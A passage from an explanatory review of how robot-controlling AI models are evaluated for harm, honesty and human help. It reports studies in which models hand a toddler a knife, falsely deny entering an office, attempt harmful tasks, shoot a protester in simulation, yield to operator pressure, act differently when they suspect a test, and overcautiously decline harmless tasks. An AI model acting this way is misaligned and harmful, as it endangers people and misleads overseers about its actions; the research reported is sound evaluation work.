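The results for $\pi_{0.5}$ show how large these effects can be. Versions trained for each test succeeded in 6.9% of runs on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, 12.8% on RoboDojo's physical tasks, 26.7% on the 12 physical tabletop tasks, and 93.6% on the fixed tasks that Nguyen and colleagues ran on a two-armed robot. The 12% figure for Robot Learning Collective's 2025 BEHAVIOR entry also comes from a modified version of $\pi_{0.5}$.

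## Harm, side effects and human help

A robot that chips a plate while loading the dishwasher usually gets the same score as one that loads the plate undamaged. In the humanoid test from Artificial Analysis, the dishwasher task counts as a success when the dish rests in the rack and the robot's hands are clear of it, and the rule doesn't cover chips or cracks. The test has a separate bonus task called "fragile dishwasher", but the headline score averages only the ten ordinary tasks. The success rate also treats all failures alike, so a robot that never picks up the plate scores the same as one that smashes it on the floor.

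Some other tasks in the same test do limit side effects. A robot can spill up to 20% of the water and still pass the plant-watering task, provided every pot gets at least 60 millilitres. For pour-over coffee, the spill limit is 5%. As with the hot iron in BEHAVIOR-1K, the rules cover only the harms that the designer thought of.

*OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulation benchmark from the University of Texas at Austin, calculates damage to objects from contact forces, heat and liquid, so it doesn't need a separate rule for each type of object. If a robot successfully picks up an egg but cracks it, the benchmark still records the crack. The results depend on how well the simulator models contact.

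### The safe success rate

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *ResponsibleRobotBench*, combine the two questions in one measure. Each run $\tau_i$ gets a 1 or a 0 for success and another for safety, and the *safe success rate* is the share of runs that get both:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Succ}(\tau_i)\,\text{Safe}(\tau_i)$$

Separate averages for success and safety can't replace the safe success rate, which is the share of runs that are both successful and safe. A robot that succeeds in 60% of its runs and is safe in 70% could have a safe success rate anywhere from 30%, if every unsafe run succeeded, to 60%, if every successful run was safe. A robot that refuses every request is perfectly safe but has a safe success rate of zero.

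The benchmark has 23 simulated task configurations. Ten include a hazard that the robot can deal with, such as a power strip beside a plant that needs watering. Eight are harmless controls. The other five are requests the robot should refuse, such as cutting a battery with a knife, and for these a safe success is impossible by definition.

The five models tested are now old, but one result still illustrates why recognising a hazard isn't enough. In a cutting task with a person's hand nearby, GPT-4o mini identified the danger in all 100 runs. It never asked for help, although it had that option, and every run ended unsafely. Adding a safety warning to the instructions made three of the models safer, but it didn't consistently raise their safe success rates, because a model can avoid the hazard and still fail to finish the job.

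The measure checks safety only at the end of the run, so a robot that watered the plant before moving the power strip to a safe place would still pass. Zhang, Dong and colleagues therefore examine the order of actions separately. Combining both checks into a single number would mean requiring safety at every step, which is easy in simulation but much harder on a physical robot, where somebody has to notice the moment of danger.

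### What models do with a robot that they wouldn't do in text

Language models have had extensive safety training, and most tests of it use text. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) checked whether the results carry over to robots. Researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot.

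The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text but did much worse with the robot. Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

These two failures need different explanations. A model may hand a toddler a knife because it hasn't recognised the knife or the toddler. That is a failure of perception, and better vision might fix it. If the model recognises both and hands the knife over anyway, the fault is in its values, or at least in how it applies them. The researchers say the models often failed to understand their environment, which points mainly to perception. The office denials are harder to excuse as failures of perception. A robot that doesn't know where it has been can deny entering a room in good faith, but the count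 of 62 covers only simulations in which the model at least suspected the truth.

The researchers warn that they designed the situations to bring out failures, so the figures aren't real-world rates. For example, the figures don't mean that a household robot running Haiku 5.5 would give a toddler a knife three times in ten. The comparison with text is more useful, because the same models looked safe in text.

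*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) separates perception from choice more directly. Each of its eleven tasks pairs a harmless request with a hazard in the scene. In one, a robot is clearing a cutting board and the only free place for the knife is a child's toy box. Alt tested six models in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to full control of a simulated arm, and always included the information revealing the hazard in the model's input. Across all six models, the share of runs with an unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm.

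In 73% of the unsafe runs, the model had flagged the hazard before acting, so a failure to detect the hazard does not explain most of these runs. When the model controlled the robot step by step, it flagged the hazard before acting in 55% of the unsafe runs and never mentioned it in 32%. In some of that 32%, the model may have detected the hazard without reporting it in writing.

The three models with openly available weights account for the whole increase in the average: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80% and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% with no trend, and the two GPT models never exceeded 10%. The Claude result seems to conflict with the Anthropic study, where Claude models got much worse with a robot. A likely reason is that Alt supplied the clue to the hazard in every setting, often in a label or a laboratory record,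 which makes the scene much easier to understand. The two studies also used different Claude models and situations.

The safest models in Alt's study also sometimes declined harmless versions of the tasks, in which a wooden spoon replaced the knife or the bacterial culture was sterile. Without such controls, a robot that does nothing would score well on a test of harm.

### Harmful requests and clumsy robots

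A robot can look safe because it is incompetent. In its RoboHarm test, the company Robocurve asked three models controlling real robot arms to do things a safe robot should refuse, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster. Each model had 100 trials, 20 for each of five tasks. The table uses the counts from the Tom's Hardware article *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

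| Model | Trials | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 97 | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 80 | 34 |
| MolmoAct2 | 100 | 71 | 6 |

MolmoAct2 completed the harm in far fewer trials than the other two models, but Robocurve attributes this to lack of ability. The model had also completed none of 100 trials on an ordinary test by the same company. A better gripper or more training could make it more dangerous even if it became no more willing to attempt harm. The 97% in the headline matches only Astra's attempt rate. The three models together attempted the harm in 248 of 300 trials, or 83%.

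All 20 of Fable's refusals came on one task, stabbing a baby doll. It was the only task with a violent verb and the only one with a human-like target, so the trial can't show which prompted the refusals. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) extends the test to seven models and gives them the same requests in text, in simulation and, for three of them, on a real robot. The models often refused a request in text but complied with it when controlling a robot.

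Harm can also be unrelated to the task. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), models controlled a simulated delivery robot whose tools included a gun. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. A benchmark that checked only whether the package arrived could have counted the runs with shootings as successes. The scene is contrived, and few delivery robots will be armed, but the scoring problem would be the same for a robot that pushed someone out of a doorway.

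### False reports

People who can't watch a robot all day have to rely on what it tells them. Most graders ignore these messages because an agent shouldn't earn a point by saying it has finished. But this means a false report doesn't lower the score either. In the τ-bench conversation about exchanging a keyboard and a thermostat, the agent gave a human colleague the wrong order status, and the run would have scored zero with or without that error.

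False reports are fairly easy to count in a simulator, because its log records where the robot went and what it moved. The rate of false reports depends on the denominator. Suppose a robot finishes 80 of 100 chores and says so truthfully, but also claims to have finished 10 of the 20 it failed. Then 10 of its 90 claims of success are false, about 11%, and it misreports half of its failures. The first figure is useful to an owner deciding whether to check the robot's work. The second is a better measure of the robot's honesty, because failing less often doesn't by itself improve it.

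For agents without a body, developers already run such tests on a large scale. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another model look for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as saying a task was finished when it wasn't. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight. But some models behave differently in text than when they control a robot, so these results are only weak evidence about what Sonnet 5.5 would say if it broke a vase while controlling one.

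Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Alt found that models often suspected a test if they met a hazard immediately, and so gave them one or two harmless jobs first. The evidence is mixed on whether suspicion makes a model behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) that respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in use. Such tests may therefore be more reliable for comparing models than for predicting how often a particular failure will happen.

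### How many clean runs show that harm is rare

Serious accidents ought to be thousands of times rarer than ordinary failures, so a test of ordinary size will usually record none at all, which proves very little. If the true rate of harm per run is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

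$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The armed delivery robot could therefore complete 30 runs without a shooting and still have a shooting rate of about 10%. To show that a rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without an incident. At a minute per run, the pace of a quick tabletop trial, that takes 500 hours. If one incident occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total.

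Harm in one task out of 10,000 isn't an especially strict target. At that rate, a robot that does 20 tasks a day in one home would cause harm about once every 500 days. Robots in 100,000 homes would cause harm about 200 times a day.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of what the robot will meet. Thirty thousand runs in one kitchen without children are weak evidence of safety in kitchens with children. The evidence may also no longer hold after a software update, because the clean record was achieved by the old version. Ando, in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, recommends checking whether earlier safety evidence still holds after every change to the model, prompt, map or set of skills.

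Staged tests like the one with the toddler avoid part of this cost. The overall rate of harm is a sum over situations $s$:

$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{harm} \mid s)$$

A staged test estimates the last term for one situation, and it needs far fewer runs because it creates the situation every time. Haiku 5.5's 30 knives in 100 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 40% for that scene. If such a scene came up once in 50,000 household tasks, the resulting rate would be six per million, and a tester who waited for that outcome in ordinary use would see it about once in 170,000 tasks. But somebody still has to find out how often the scene occurs, which a staged test can't measure, and staged tests can't cover situations that nobody thought to stage.

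### The record that self-driving cars have

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, did the same calculation earlier for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes in the United States were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do that.

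Test tracks and simulators could never supply this much exposure to real traffic, so the main evidence now comes from paying passengers' journeys on public roads. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, compared its cars with human drivers in the same cities over 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel, up to January 2025. They report 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The comparison comes from the company itself and depends on how well the human figures match the roads and conditions its cars drive in, but the differences are large. The mileage is still too low to draw conclusions about deaths, at about a fifth of what Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires.

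Household robots have no equivalent record. Miles are an obvious way to measure a car's exposure to risk, and police and insurers have counted human crashes for decades. Nobody keeps comparable figures on how often people break a glass or scald a child per hour of housework, so it would be hard to say whether a robot was safer than the person it replaced. Regulators also let Waymo build up its mileage in stages, with safety drivers first. Household robots could also be introduced in stages, starting with ones too weak or slow to do much damage, but the early evidence would then apply mainly to robots of that kind.

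Near misses can give developers earlier warning than accidents because they are more common. Examples include a knife that slides towards the edge of the counter and an arm that stops just short of someone's face. Ando says developers should report near misses. He also argues that safety should act as a gate, so that a robot would have to meet a minimum safety standard before its other results counted.

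### How competitions count human help

A person can raise a robot's success rate by moving a chair out of its way, restarting it or taking over the controls. If a test doesn't record this help, its score can partly reflect what the person did.

The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, penalized human help. The household event, set in an apartment, was worth up to 300 points: 75 for tidying the living room, 100 for folding clothes, and 125 for washing and hanging laundry. Partway through, the robot had to stop, bring in a parcel and go back to work. According to *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026), if a person intervened at any point, the judges treated the whole run as remote control and halved its weight. Robots also lost points for collisions, dropped items and crossing boundaries.

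The rule is simple and hard to dispute, but it measures help crudely. A robot that earned 240 points and needed one nudge would finish with 120, the same as if a person had steered it throughout. An autonomous robot with 130 would beat it either way. After the first intervention, a team has no reason to avoid more. Because collisions deduct points but don't disqualify a run, a team can make up for knocking something over by folding more clothes.

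Ando's proposed reporting card would add more detail, including the success rate without intervention, how often people stepped in, how long they spent in remote control, and how much mental effort it took. Mental effort is easy to overlook. If an operator has to watch a robot constantly in case it needs help, the work is full-time even when the robot needs help only once an hour.

Evaluations should treat a robot's requests for help separately. Asking whether a pan is still in use could be sensible, and halving the robot's score for asking would encourage guessing. But a robot that asks about everything saves nobody any work. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found that asking for help also doesn't guarantee success, since a model can keep asking while the physical error that caused the problem remains. A fair test would therefore record whether each request was necessary and whether the task went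 better afterwards.

### Testing people and AI together

If people will supervise robots, instruct them and repair their mistakes, there is a good case for testing robots and people together. A robot that scores well alone may be hard to supervise, and a weaker one that explains what it is doing may produce better results with a person. People can also make the results worse. When a model in Alt's study declined a dangerous task, a scripted operator pushed back up to three times, first with reassurance, then by claiming authority and finally by pointing out the consequences of refusing. Models gave way about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat, which a test without an operator would not have shown.

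Anthropic's Project Fetch is a small example of testing an AI model together with real people. Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers into two teams, one with Claude and one without, and asked both to program a four-legged robot. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams completed. At one point a robot charged towards one of the teams, and the organiser had to grab it and switch it off. Nobody was hurt, but a table of completion times would not include the incident.

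Random assignment strengthens the case that Claude caused the difference, but a comparison of only two teams is still weak evidence. The four people who got Claude might have been better programmers or worked together more smoothly. Teammates share ideas and mistakes, so the experiment compares two teams rather than eight independent people. Repeating it with dozens of teams would largely solve this problem but take considerable staff time.

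Even a large experiment of this kind would measure the benefit of having Claude available, not Claude's contribution alone, because the people chose when to ask, which suggestions to ignore and what to fix. To see what each side contributes, testers need to compare people alone, the AI alone and both together on the same tasks. A person who doesn't raise the score above what the AI achieves alone may still improve safety.

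The comparison can also go out of date quickly. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) notes that in Anthropic's follow-up, Claude Opus 4.7 worked without human help and was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on all the tasks the teams had completed. The people in the first experiment had worked with an older model, so this doesn't show that they were slowing Claude down. Anthropic describes a pattern in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models do most of the work alone. The newer models still had trouble moving a beach ball precisely, which is the "fetch" in the project's name.
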